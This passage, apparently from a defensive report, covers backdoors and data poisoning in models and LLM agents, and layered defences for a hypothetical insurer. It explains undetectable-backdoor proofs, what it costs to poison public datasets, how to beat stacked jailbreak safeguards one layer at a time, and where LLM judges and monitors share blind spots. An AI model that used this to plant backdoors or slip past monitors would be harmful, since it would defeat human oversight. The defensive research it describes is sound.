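Haselhorst and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on the Harry Potter model by penalising it during training for activations that differed from the clean model's. They conclude that this attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but their figures leave some room for doubt. In one version, the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts, while the topic that reveals it fell from first place to 31st. A tester who read only the top ten would have missed it, and a backdoor that works half the time may be enough for an attacker. The same backdoor also activated on 8% of prompts that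 should not have activated it, so ordinary testing might catch it. They call this part of their analysis preliminary.

Activations are easier to use once the tester has examples of the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It broke the activations down into simpler features and found some that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But locating a backdoor doesn't show a tester how to remove it. A feature that detects the trigger does not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching it off may not disable the backdoor. Similarly, in Khilar's study, restoring all the weights that the method reads to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%.

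Researchers have also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations and predict whether it is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that such probes almost perfectly distinguished when experimental models would misbehave from when they would not, even when trained on generic pairs of statements unrelated to the trigger. A probe reacts when a prompt contains the trigger, so a tester can't use it to find an unknown trigger, but the insurer could leave it running to detect triggered prompts.

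### Reading the training data

Testers can find poisoning more directly in the training data than in the weights, if they can get the data. Every poisoned conversation in SilentCall contains an upload to the same storage address, so a tester who counted the addresses in the training set would have found one that appeared thousands of times. Testers can also run the training examples through the finished model and look for a cluster whose activations differ from the rest.

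The insurer can use these methods on its own claims and customer conversations, but not on the text used to train the model it downloaded, because it doesn't have that text. A search for suspicious records would probably miss the fraud ring's claims, since they are genuine and correctly labeled.

Records of the training run helped very little with SilentCall. The researchers trained four agents on the same mixture of data, changing only the random starting conditions. The final training errors were almost identical, but the attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%, so an engineer watching the error could not have told which agents had a working backdoor.

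### Poisoning a copy of the pipeline

Testers who control the whole training pipeline can plant their own backdoor trigger instead of searching for one that someone else planted. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) proposed this in *Mithridates* as a way for ordinary engineers to measure how much poisoning a pipeline can withstand. The method predates the current generation of agents but remains useful.

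The engineers first choose a test backdoor that is very easy to learn. For images, the model must associate a popular label with a random pattern that covers 5% of the picture. For text, the pattern is a long run of unusual tokens. The engineers add the pattern to 0.001% of the training examples, train a model, and measure how often it gives the chosen label to new inputs with the pattern. They repeat this with larger shares, up to 1%. The success rate usually stays low at first and then rises steeply. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov define the resistance point as the share at which this rise begins to slow, but for simplicity they use the share at which the success rate is about halfway between its lowest and highest values.

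They chose a large trigger pattern so that the result would be a cautious estimate. A real attacker would want a smaller or subtler one, which takes more poisoned examples to teach. An attacker willing to cover 5% of the picture would not need to poison anything, because evasion attacks with patches of that size already fool unmodified models.

The engineers can then look for training settings that make the pipeline harder to poison, such as a different learning rate or deliberate noise in the labels. Companies already search for settings that improve accuracy. Mithridates adds the test backdoor to the data during this search and favours settings under which the model does well on its real task but doesn't learn the backdoor. The table shows the results for four tasks, with the paper's percentages converted into numbers of examples.

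| Task | Training examples | Accuracy before and after the search | Poisoned examples at the resistance point, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 89.3%, 86.5% | 3, 16 |
| Photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 1,281,167 | 57.9%, 54.6% | 51, 128 |
| Is this celebrity smiling? (CelebA) | 162,770 | 92.8%, 91.4% | 50, 197 |
| Does one text imply another? (RTE) | 2,490 | 70.2%, 68.9% | 10, 39 |

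The easy test backdoor needed only three poisoned images out of 50,000. On the same photographs, a clean-label attack needed about 9 images before the search and 33 afterwards. A backdoor whose pattern moved and changed size needed 128 before and 388 afterwards. The better settings therefore also helped against attacks that the search had not used.

Accuracy falls as resistance rises. On CIFAR-10, settings that raised the resistance point about ninefold lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, and a hundredfold increase lowered it by 42. The loss is also uneven. When the researchers removed 90% of the cat pictures, the resistant settings made the model worse at recognising cats, because a model that learns little from small groups of odd examples also learns little from rare but genuine ones. In the insurer's case, that might mean more mistakes on claims for vintage cars.

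Mithridates is the closest method in this section to a penetration test for poisoning. In both, a company authorises a limited attack on its own system and learns whether it works. The testers choose the trigger, so they can measure success directly, and another team can repeat the attack. Like a penetration test, Mithridates measures how vulnerable the system is but doesn't show whether someone has already attacked it. Models can learn several backdoors that don't interfere with each other, so an already poisoned pipeline would give about the same result as a clean one.

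Suppose the insurer trains its classifier on 300,000 claims and finds a resistance point of 0.02%, or 60 claims (invented figures). One garage could file that many genuine claims in a few months. If the insurer then allows at most 20 claims from any one garage into the training set, the ring needs at least three garages. The insurer can set this limit without knowing whether the ring exists. The audit also takes fairly little compute. For CIFAR-10, it takes 27 training runs of about ten minutes each, or four and a half hours on one graphics processor, although searching for better settings takes several hundred more runs.

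An adaptive attacker could look for a trigger that is even easier to learn than the test pattern. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared one published attack designed to need very few examples, and it needed over ten times the share of examples that their own pattern did. This supports their estimate but doesn't prove that no easier trigger exists. They also assume that the attacker controls only part of the data, so the resistance point doesn't limit someone who can replace the file in the model registry.

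A percentage could mislead the insurer as its data grows if an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. The insurer should also record the number of claims, and repeat the audit after large changes.

Mithridates covers only models that sort inputs into classes. For its support agent, the insurer could repeat the SilentCall experiment with a harmless payload, such as opening a claim for a fictitious customer, and measure how many poisoned conversations it takes to make the agent do this reliably.

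### The limits that theory sets

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors will escape every practical detector, including future ones.

Their result for black-box testers uses digital signatures. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anyone can check. The attacker adds hidden code to the model that tests whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the model gives the answer the attacker chose, and otherwise it behaves as before. The attacker can turn almost any input into a trigger by making small changes that encode a signature. To find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, testers without the key would have to forge a signature,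 which they can't do with a realistic amount of computing power if the signature scheme is secure.

A white-box tester might notice the part of the model that checks signatures, so hiding a backdoor from someone who can read everything requires a different construction. It applies to simple two-layer networks whose first layer is random and only the second is trained. The attacker draws the first layer's numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern, then runs the training algorithm unchanged. Even with all the weights and the training data, a tester cannot efficiently distinguish the backdoored network from an honest one. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, which Khilar identifies as Continuous Learning With Errors for one type of network and sparse principal component analysis for another. Both involve finding hidden structure in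 data that looks random. Most specialists believe these problems are hard, but nobody has proved it.

Khilar also lists later work that extends such results to more realistic image models. For one class of deep networks, a proof by Bogdanov and colleagues holds even against testers with unlimited computing power. A company therefore can't reasonably hope for a scanner that certifies every model, whatever its source.

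The theorems prove only that some backdoors are undetectable. SilentCall's backdoor came from ordinary fine-tuning, and three methods found it. The theorems also assume that the attacker builds the model or controls the random numbers used in its training, and a fraud ring that can only submit claims can do neither. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that this difference matters a great deal. An attacker who poisons the data needs the model to learn to recognise the trigger from examples. A model is unlikely to learn to check cryptographic signatures this way, because they are designed so that nobody can learn to recognise or produce them without the right key. Kaneko argues that if a trigger is simple enough for the model to learn, a tester with the weights can reconstruct it. The argument concerns what is possible in principle and does not provide a tool that works on large models today.

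The proofs also apply only to testers who examine a model before anyone uses the backdoor. A monitor could still detect that the agent has sent a refund to an account that no customer owns.

The insurer therefore faces the greatest danger from the downloaded model, because its publisher controlled all of its training. If that publisher is malicious and expert, the insurer's testers may be unable to find the backdoor by inspection, however much access they have. The insurer would then have to rely on knowing who made the model and on limiting what the agent can do.

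## What makes an adversary advanced

A malicious, expert publisher can hide a backdoor from every tester, but few attackers are in that position. In security reports, "advanced" often refers to the most dangerous attackers, but the word covers several properties that don't always occur together.

With money and working time, an attacker can buy servers and stolen passwords and keep a team on one target. Skill lets the team find flaws nobody has published, or train a backdoor that survives fine-tuning. Some attackers, such as a contractor who labels claims, have inside access from the start, and others can reach a target through its suppliers. Patience is different from working time. The fraud ring that builds up a good record for one garage may do only a few hours' work a month, but it has to wait until the insurer retrains the classifier. Knowledge of the defences makes an attacker adaptive,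 and some of it is free because researchers publish their detectors.

### RAND's five categories

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, sorts attacks into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC) according to the resources behind each attack. RAND consulted security and AI experts to develop the categories.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
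|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing prepared |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or the insider's own access |
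| OC4, standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public research | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades |

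RAND acknowledges that it reduces funding, expertise, staff, prior access and infrastructure to a single scale. Each category is supposed to include everything the lower ones can do, but OC3 doesn't fit this well because it includes both insiders and outside criminals. A claims clerk with no security training can already relabel a claim, while ten professional criminals outside the company would first have to break in. RAND groups them because defending against either takes about the same investment.

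RAND wrote these categories for the theft of weights and explicitly left out the poisoning of training data. A thief has to get a large file out of the company, terabytes in size for the most capable models, while a poisoner has to get a small amount of data in, often through a public channel. At its higher security levels, RAND recommends hardware that limits how fast data can leave the weight store, but this would not stop a malicious claim submitted through the insurer's website. The thief is also finished once the file is out, whereas the poisoner must wait for the next training run and, with a backdoor, later present the trigger to the model. Poisoning therefore depends more on patience and the right position than theft does, and often less on money.

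The difference between theft and tampering is clearest with open-weight models. RAND sees no value in securing copies of a model that anyone can download, which is right where theft is the concern. But the insurer built its support agent on such a model, so it has good reason to check whether somebody altered the weights before it downloaded them.

### The price of poisoning public data

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an attacker could get poisoned examples into public datasets used to train large models. They assumed a relatively unskilled attacker with little money and no inside knowledge.

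The first attack in "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical", split-view poisoning, involves buying expired web domains that a dataset links to. In most of the datasets studied, each link leads to an image and comes with a fixed caption. The attacker can replace the image but not the caption, so they look for domains whose captions suit their purpose. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so when it came out in August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000.

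To see what such an attacker could achieve, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack succeeded 60% of the time in making the model misclassify a chosen picture as the attacker wanted. They also bought a few expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, without serving any poisoned images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

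The second method, frontrunning, exploits datasets that copy a public website on a schedule. Wikipedia's editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the site, and a bad edit made just before a snapshot stays in it permanently. The English Wikipedia takes snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month and copies the articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would copy a given article. From past edits, they estimated that an attacker could get at least 6.5% of malicious edits into a snapshot if Wikipedia did nothing else to stop them. For the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2%.

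Editing Wikipedia is free, but poisoning enough articles would take thousands of edits. Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents for their gibberish backdoor. If 6.5% of malicious edits made it into the snapshot, an attacker would have to make about 3,850 edits to poison that many articles. Wikipedia would probably block the accounts long before that, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker could improve the odds by choosing quiet articles or trying the same article repeatedly.

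The researchers told the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied. Six of these datasets now come with a SHA-256 hash for each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and the most popular download tool has an option to check it. Three datasets published after the paper first appeared had no hashes when the researchers revised it. Checking hashes can also reject harmless images, because websites routinely resize and re-encode pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Carlini and colleagues also notified Wikipedia and suggested copying articles in random order or delaying each snapshot so that editors could correct it first. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but the paper does not report any change to the snapshots.

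Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of earlier split-view poisoning and found none. The only suspicious domain in the 2018 dataset belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement.

### Why cheap attacks are not only for weak attackers

Sixty dollars is well within the budget RAND assigns to an amateur, its lowest category of attacker, so an amateur could place poisoned data in a dataset that large companies use. They may have trouble exploiting it, because they can't choose who downloads the dataset and may wait years for a model trained on it. A useful backdoor may also need much more data. Hu and colleagues' agent reliably ran the attacker's command only after training on about 500,000 poisoned documents.

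Advanced attackers also use simple methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that keeps the same five categories, describes a workshop in which 20 experts considered how attackers might steal AI developers' techniques. They judged that even OC1 attackers could feasibly use exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, tricks on employees and compromised software suppliers. Poisoning open-source machine-learning components was among the attacks that scored highly for every category. These methods succeed mainly because defenders make mistakes, so a state group has no reason to avoid them. If the insurer finds that an intruder used a password from an old notebook, it can't conclude that the intruder was an amateur.

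The price of an attack is also a poor guide to whether a state can afford it. RAND points out that a state group develops its tools once and reuses them many times, so one more attack costs it much less than the same attack would cost a newcomer. Amateurs, by contrast, are numerous. If 300 of them tried independently, each with a 1% chance of success (invented figures), at least one would succeed about 95% of the time.

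### What an authorised test cannot imitate

Two testers working for three weeks put in six person-weeks, which is roughly the effort behind an attack at RAND's OC2 level. An OC4 attacker has 100 people for a year, or about 5,200 person-weeks. The insurer could hire a bigger team, but no realistic budget would pay for nearly 900 times as much work.

Other differences would remain even with unlimited money. Testers have to report before the test's end date, so they can't file honest claims through a garage for eight months or wait for a careless engineer to be on holiday. According to RAND, most advanced intruders stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them.

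Testers also can't recruit an employee the way a criminal would. RAND's list of attacks includes bribery, extortion and getting an accomplice hired. The rules of engagement may let testers send a fake email or phone the helpdesk under a false name. But offering an adjuster a real bribe, or threatening her family, would wrong her whatever she decided, and her refusal would be little evidence of how her colleagues would respond.

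Suppliers are a further problem because the insurer can authorise attacks only on its own systems, not on the company that published its agent's model, the website it downloaded the model from, or the firm that labels its claims. Real attackers aren't bound by that limit, and Hugging Face, a public source of models, was breached in July 2026.

Testers can address much of this by starting from assumed access. The insurer can give them the contractor's account or let them play the supplier, instead of making them bribe the contractor or break into the supplier. The test then skips the step that testers can't imitate and examines what the attacker could do next. The insider scenarios in Scarfone and colleagues' guide are a simple version. For companies that want protection against OC3, RAND recommends more, including an elite external team with access to the system's design and code and instructions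 to test insider threats. It says these companies must assume attackers will have access or abilities nobody expected.

The insurer can partly simulate a patient attacker by running several months of claims through a copy of the training pipeline in an afternoon. This would show how many claims the ring needs, but not whether an adjuster would have become suspicious of the garage in the fifth month, because no adjuster would have handled the claims over those months.

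A test that starts from assumed access also doesn't measure how likely an attacker is to gain that access. If the testers do serious damage from a contractor's account, the insurer still doesn't know whether one contractor in ten would take a bribe or one in ten thousand. It has to judge that from other evidence, such as its experience of employee fraud. But it may not need the figure to decide that one contractor should not be able to relabel thousands of claims.

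### Attackers with AI assistance

Skill is the property of advanced attackers that AI is making easier to acquire. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives AI models self-contained hacking tasks and estimates how long a human expert would need for each. It uses the results to calculate the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, reports a February 2026 estimate that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

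These figures are uncertain, partly because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. But the estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in 6 of 10 attempts. The company's network had no active defences, and the model started with a foothold inside it.

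AISI next spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The models had to take administrative control of the fictional company's research systems, starting without a password for any of them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

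That run belongs in RAND's lowest category by time and money. But an amateur could not simply have repeated it, because AISI had disabled the safeguards that make public versions of these models refuse such work. The range had automated protection but no security staff to respond to alerts. Some Windows protections were off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better start than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC, who says the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. It also does not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But Haigh thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity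 test* (2026) reports.

Safeguards are less of an obstacle with open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can try to train the safeguards away. In mid-2026, AISI found that an open-weight model trailed the best models by four to seven months on its hacking tests, down from six to ten months for models from the first nine months of 2025. Nobody has shown that the shorter gap also holds for something as hard as Zero Energy, but if it does, an amateur could download a comparable model during 2027.

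None of these tests involved poisoning. AI can help a poisoner who needs a large amount of plausible text. SilentCall, for example, used language models to write about 9,000 conversations for its attack. AI can also help an outsider break into the training folder. But it can't make the insurer retrain any sooner, and the fraud ring would still need a cooperative garage.

The value of a clean penetration test depends on how skilled attackers are now and on what the insurer has changed since the test. If the 4.7-month doubling continued, which AISI does not claim to predict, models would be completing tasks about six times as long a year after the test. Attackers' abilities can also improve suddenly. An owner who had tested the Zero Energy network only with GPT-5.6 Sol would have had a clean report, but a newer model then broke in on all 12 attempts. According to Engadget, the NCSC now advises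 organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. Findings stay valid longer than clean results because a weakness such as a writable training folder remains a problem until someone fixes it.

### Three attackers and the insurer

The table describes three hypothetical attackers who might poison the insurer's models. The fraudster and the contractor attack the classifier, and the state group attacks the support agent.

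| | Fraudster filing claims | Bribed contractor | State group inside a model supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and time | A few thousand dollars and some evenings | Someone else's bribe | Millions of dollars and a full-time team |
| Skill | Knows insurance fraud | Knows how to label claims | Expert in intrusion and model training |
| Inside access | None | Labels claims every day | None at the insurer |
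| Reach into suppliers | One friendly garage | None | Controls the supplier's training |
| Patience | Months | Until the contract ends | Years |
| Knowledge of the defences | Sees which claims go through | Knows the labelling rules and some of the checks | Can try published detectors on its own model |
| Closest RAND category | OC1 or OC2 | OC3 | OC4 or OC5 |

The fraudster is the weakest of these adversaries by RAND's measure, but a test of permissions would miss the poisoning attack. The insurer would have to poison a copy of its pipeline to learn how vulnerable it is.

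The contractor needs no technical skill and can work much faster. If the classifier fails at 60 poisoned claims, as in the earlier example, the contractor could supply 60 false labels in a morning. With the contractor's account, testers can check whether one person can label that many claims without review, and whether contractors can choose which claims they see. The insurer can authorise this test, which costs little and covers an attacker who could do a lot of damage for a modest bribe.

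A state group probably doesn't care about this insurer's refunds, but it might plant a backdoor in the insurer's model because thousands of companies use the same model, or because one of the insurer's customers is a politician whose medical records it wants. The insurer therefore can't assume that being unimportant makes it safe. Its testers can't count on finding the backdoor, but they can replace the agent's model in a copy of the system with one that deliberately misuses its tools, then measure how much money and how many medical records it gets before something stops it.

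## When several layers of defence protect better than one

If the support agent's model has a backdoor that no tester can find, layered security means the insurer can still rely on the other controls around the agent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates this with the Swiss cheese model from accident research. Each protection is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident normally happens only when the holes line up. The paper is about techniques for making AI systems behave safely, but the principle is much older. A nuclear plant, for example, needs reliable equipment, instruments that show when something has gone wrong, and a plan for emergencies.

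### What a layer can do

A control can prevent an attack, detect it, limit its damage or help the company recover. The insurer prevents some attacks by stopping clerks from writing to the training folder, and detects others with an alert when an unexpected file appears there. A cap on refunds limits the damage, and a stored copy of an earlier classifier helps the insurer recover.

These functions depend on each other. An alert achieves nothing unless somebody reads it and acts. Suppose the insurer caps the agent's total refunds at $5,000 a day and an attacker has found a way to trigger them. If staff review refunds once a week, the attacker can take up to $35,000 before anyone notices. If they review refunds daily, the attacker can take at most about $5,000. Without the cap, neither schedule limits the loss. Recovery also depends on detection, because the insurer has to know when the attack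 began to choose a copy of the classifier that predates it.

Repeating one control is different from adding a layer. If the insurer runs the same malware scanner on two servers, both copies use the same signatures and will miss the same malicious file. The second copy helps only if the first server crashes. Two adjusters who label the same claim are closer to being two layers, provided that each decides before seeing the other's label. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) similarly argues that a person checking an AI model's work is no longer independent of the model if they read its output before making their own judgement.

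### The arithmetic of joint failure

Let *m*ᵢ be the probability that layer *i* misses an attack. If the misses are independent, so that one layer missing an attack doesn't make the others more or less likely to miss it, all *n* layers miss it with probability *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks will then all miss only one attack in 1,000. Dung and Mai calculate that ten such layers would all miss one in ten billion. If the ten always failed together, they would miss 10% of attacks, the same as a single layer.

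Real layers usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose a common cause disables all three layers 5% of the time, perhaps because one administrator's password controls them all and attackers sometimes steal it. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, so when the common cause is absent it must miss about 5.3% (0.05 ÷ 0.95). The chance that all three miss is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.050.

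This is 5.0%, fifty times as high as 0.1%. An owner who tested each layer separately would measure 10% in both and could not tell the two cases apart.

Nearly all of the 5.0% comes from the common cause, so a fourth layer that depends on the same password would barely reduce it. A fourth layer outside the administrator's control would halve the figure to 2.5%, even if it missed half of the attacks.

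Layers can also fail together without sharing a password or anything else, because some attacks are hard for every layer to catch. Suppose two checks each miss 5% of ordinary forged claims and 55% of very good forgeries, and one forgery in ten is very good. Each check then misses 10% overall. Even if the two checks are independent on any particular forgery, they both miss 3.25% of forgeries, compared with the 1% that multiplying their overall rates would predict. Ghanem uses a model from software reliability to write this as

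P(both miss) = E[*a*] × E[*b*] + Cov(*a*, *b*),

where *a* and *b* are the two checks' chances of missing a given case, and the covariance measures how far the same cases are hard for both. Here it is 2.25 percentage points. These averages also assume an ordinary mixture of forgeries. A skilled attacker would submit only very good ones, and both checks would miss about 30% of those.

### Attackers choose the route

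Multiplying miss rates only makes sense for layers that the same attack has to pass. Suppose three independent layers protect the public claims form and let through 0.1% of attacks. The firm that labels claims for the insurer submits its labels through a single check that misses 10% of attacks. An attacker who can use either route will go through the labelling firm and succeed 10% of the time.

If the insurer adds a fourth layer with a 10% miss rate to the claims form, the joint miss rate there falls to 0.01%, but this attacker still has a 10% chance of success through the labelling route. Adding the same layer to the labelling route instead reduces that chance to 1%. The insurer should therefore calculate the joint miss rate for each route and first strengthen the one with the highest rate.

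The layers on the form still help against a fraudster who knows nobody at the labelling firm. The insurer can also add a layer that covers both routes by checking the finished classifier, since false claims and false labels both affect it through training. This check would miss many backdoors, though.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers once hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

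In one experiment, researchers had students at two universities write 27 versions of a small anti-missile program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

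Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. But at least two versions failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with the roughly 126 that the paper's statistics imply if failures had been independent. In two cases, eight versions failed at once. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved students from both universities, so a common teacher could not explain them. For example, four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

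Knight and Leveson warn that their result may not apply to other programs and does not show that N-version programming never works. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI agents had written in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many contained the same geometric mistake, even when different agents had written them in different languages.

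Combining the programs by majority vote still reduced failures. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and groups of three failed 131 times. Most of the gain came from outvoting a few bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no group failed more than 419 times. A group of three fails only when at least two members fail together, so voting cannot remove a mistake that most members share. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems. According to Ghanem, a majority vote among five of its programs achieved less than half the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently.

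These experiments concern accidental faults, and a single security layer can often stop an attack without a majority of layers agreeing. But they show that having separate authors, tools and employers doesn't guarantee independent failures.

Independence is also hard to prove. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at extremely low failure rates. By the 3/*n* rule, the insurer would need to stop all of 30 billion independent test attacks to be 95% confident that its layers jointly miss fewer than one attack in ten billion.

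### What each added gate caught

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured joint failures among five gates, which are controls that check an AI agent's proposed action before it runs. The study used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a gate should block. One gate consisted of 174 text-matching rules, and the other four were language models acting as judges.

Two of the judges each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions. They both missed 29 of the same actions, compared with about 6 if their misses had been independent. The rules missed more than either judge, about 75, but one of these judges missed only 7 of the same actions, close to the 8 expected if their misses were independent. A company that already had this judge would therefore gain more by adding the rules, which caught 52 of its 59 misses, than by adding the other judge, which caught 30.

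These figures count an action as caught if the gate refers it to a human reviewer. Yang also used a stricter count, in which an action is caught only if the gate blocks it. Under that count, the median correlation between two judges' misses was 0.43, and the correlation was significant for all six pairs of judges. The median correlation between the rules' misses and a judge's was 0.01, and none of the four pairs had a significant correlation. A judge from another vendor was tested on two of the three sets of actions, and its misses correlated with the other judges' misses about as strongly as those did with each other.

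Yang converts joint miss rates into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint rate by the logarithm of the layers' geometric mean miss rate. For the two judges that each missed 59 actions, this gives ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105), or about 1.3 layers. Under the stricter count, two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and the rules combined with one judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1.

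The table shows the results of Yang's adding another gate to three judges, using the stricter count. Before the addition, the four possible groups of three, drawn from four judges, missed 19, 22, 25 and 32 dangerous actions.

| Added gate | Share it misses alone | Extra actions caught, for each group of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 17, 19, 22, 28 |
| Rule layer with extra cloud rules | 11.1% | 17, 19, 22, 28 |
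| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 0, 3, 6, 13 |
| A simpler list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 2, 3, 2, 2 |

The cloud rules improved the rule layer's results when it was used alone, but they caught no actions that all the judges had missed. The simpler list performed poorly alone but did catch a few of those actions. Under the more lenient count, the rule layer's advantage over a fourth judge was much smaller: it caught 31 additional actions across the four groups, compared with 21 for the judge.

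The study's main limitation is that no attacker adapted to the gates. Yang's own project also supplied the rules and all three sets of actions, and the team had added rules after seeing some of them. The rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in a set about cloud systems and similar software, which they were not written for. On another team's data, where every gate missed most cases, the rules and judges were only about halfway between failing together and failing independently. Yang says the data do not establish that the rules and judges fail independently even on the original sets.

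### The case for layers against advanced attackers

An attacker who knows the defences can look for weaknesses that the layers share, so measurements on ordinary attacks are not enough to show how well layers work against advanced adversaries. The argument that layers still help against these adversaries has three premises.

1. Any single control will miss some attacks.
2. An advanced attacker adapts the attack to the controls.
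3. If the layers work differently, the attacker has to solve several problems with one attack, without anyone noticing the attempts.

Therefore, differing layers can protect better against an advanced attacker than one control can.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, provide evidence for the first two premises. They tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. A filter that looks for improbable text blocked all 100 prompts ending in a string of odd characters, but none of 100 prompts that an automated attack had written in fluent sentences. The best safeguard, a separate model trained to recognise harmful requests and answers, cut the fluent attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. When a different attack used a language model to rewrite its own prompts, 19% got past this safeguard.

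Premise 3 is less certain. Suppose each of three independent layers stops 99 of every 100 variants of an attack. An attacker who cannot tell which layer stopped an attempt needs about a million attempts on average. If error messages identify the layer, the attacker may be able to get past one layer at a time and need only about 300 attempts. This works when a change that gets past one layer doesn't undo progress on another. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite a study in which McKenzie and colleagues defeated a set of safeguards this way, breaking its stages in sequence. The insurer should therefore avoid telling outsiders which check rejected a claim or a request.

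Adding layers increases an attacker's risk of discovery because getting through them takes more attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of alerting somebody, an attacker who needs 100 attempts to get through one layer has about a 37% chance of going unnoticed. If several layers take 300 attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. This advantage disappears if the attacker can practise privately on copies of the layers. At least one layer should therefore use something outsiders cannot copy, such as an insurer's private record of which bank account belongs to which customer.

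The layers also need to differ enough that one attack can't defeat them all. If the insurer monitors its agent with a judge built on the same downloaded model, a single backdoor could make the agent misbehave and the judge approve. Buying the judge from another company may not help, because the two companies may have trained on the same public text or started from the same model. Ghanem hypothesises that one poisoned source could corrupt several checks at once, but nobody has yet measured this for AI systems that build, defend and test the same software.

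The premises therefore support using layers with different inputs and methods, under the control of different people, much more than they support buying three products of the same kind.

### Complexity, cost and false confidence

Every layer is another component that can break or give an attacker a way in. Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can make even hardware less reliable because it adds components. For example, if a monitor reads all of the agent's conversations, an attacker could steal them through the monitor. The insurer can reduce the risk the monitor adds by letting it read conversations but not change records or pay refunds.

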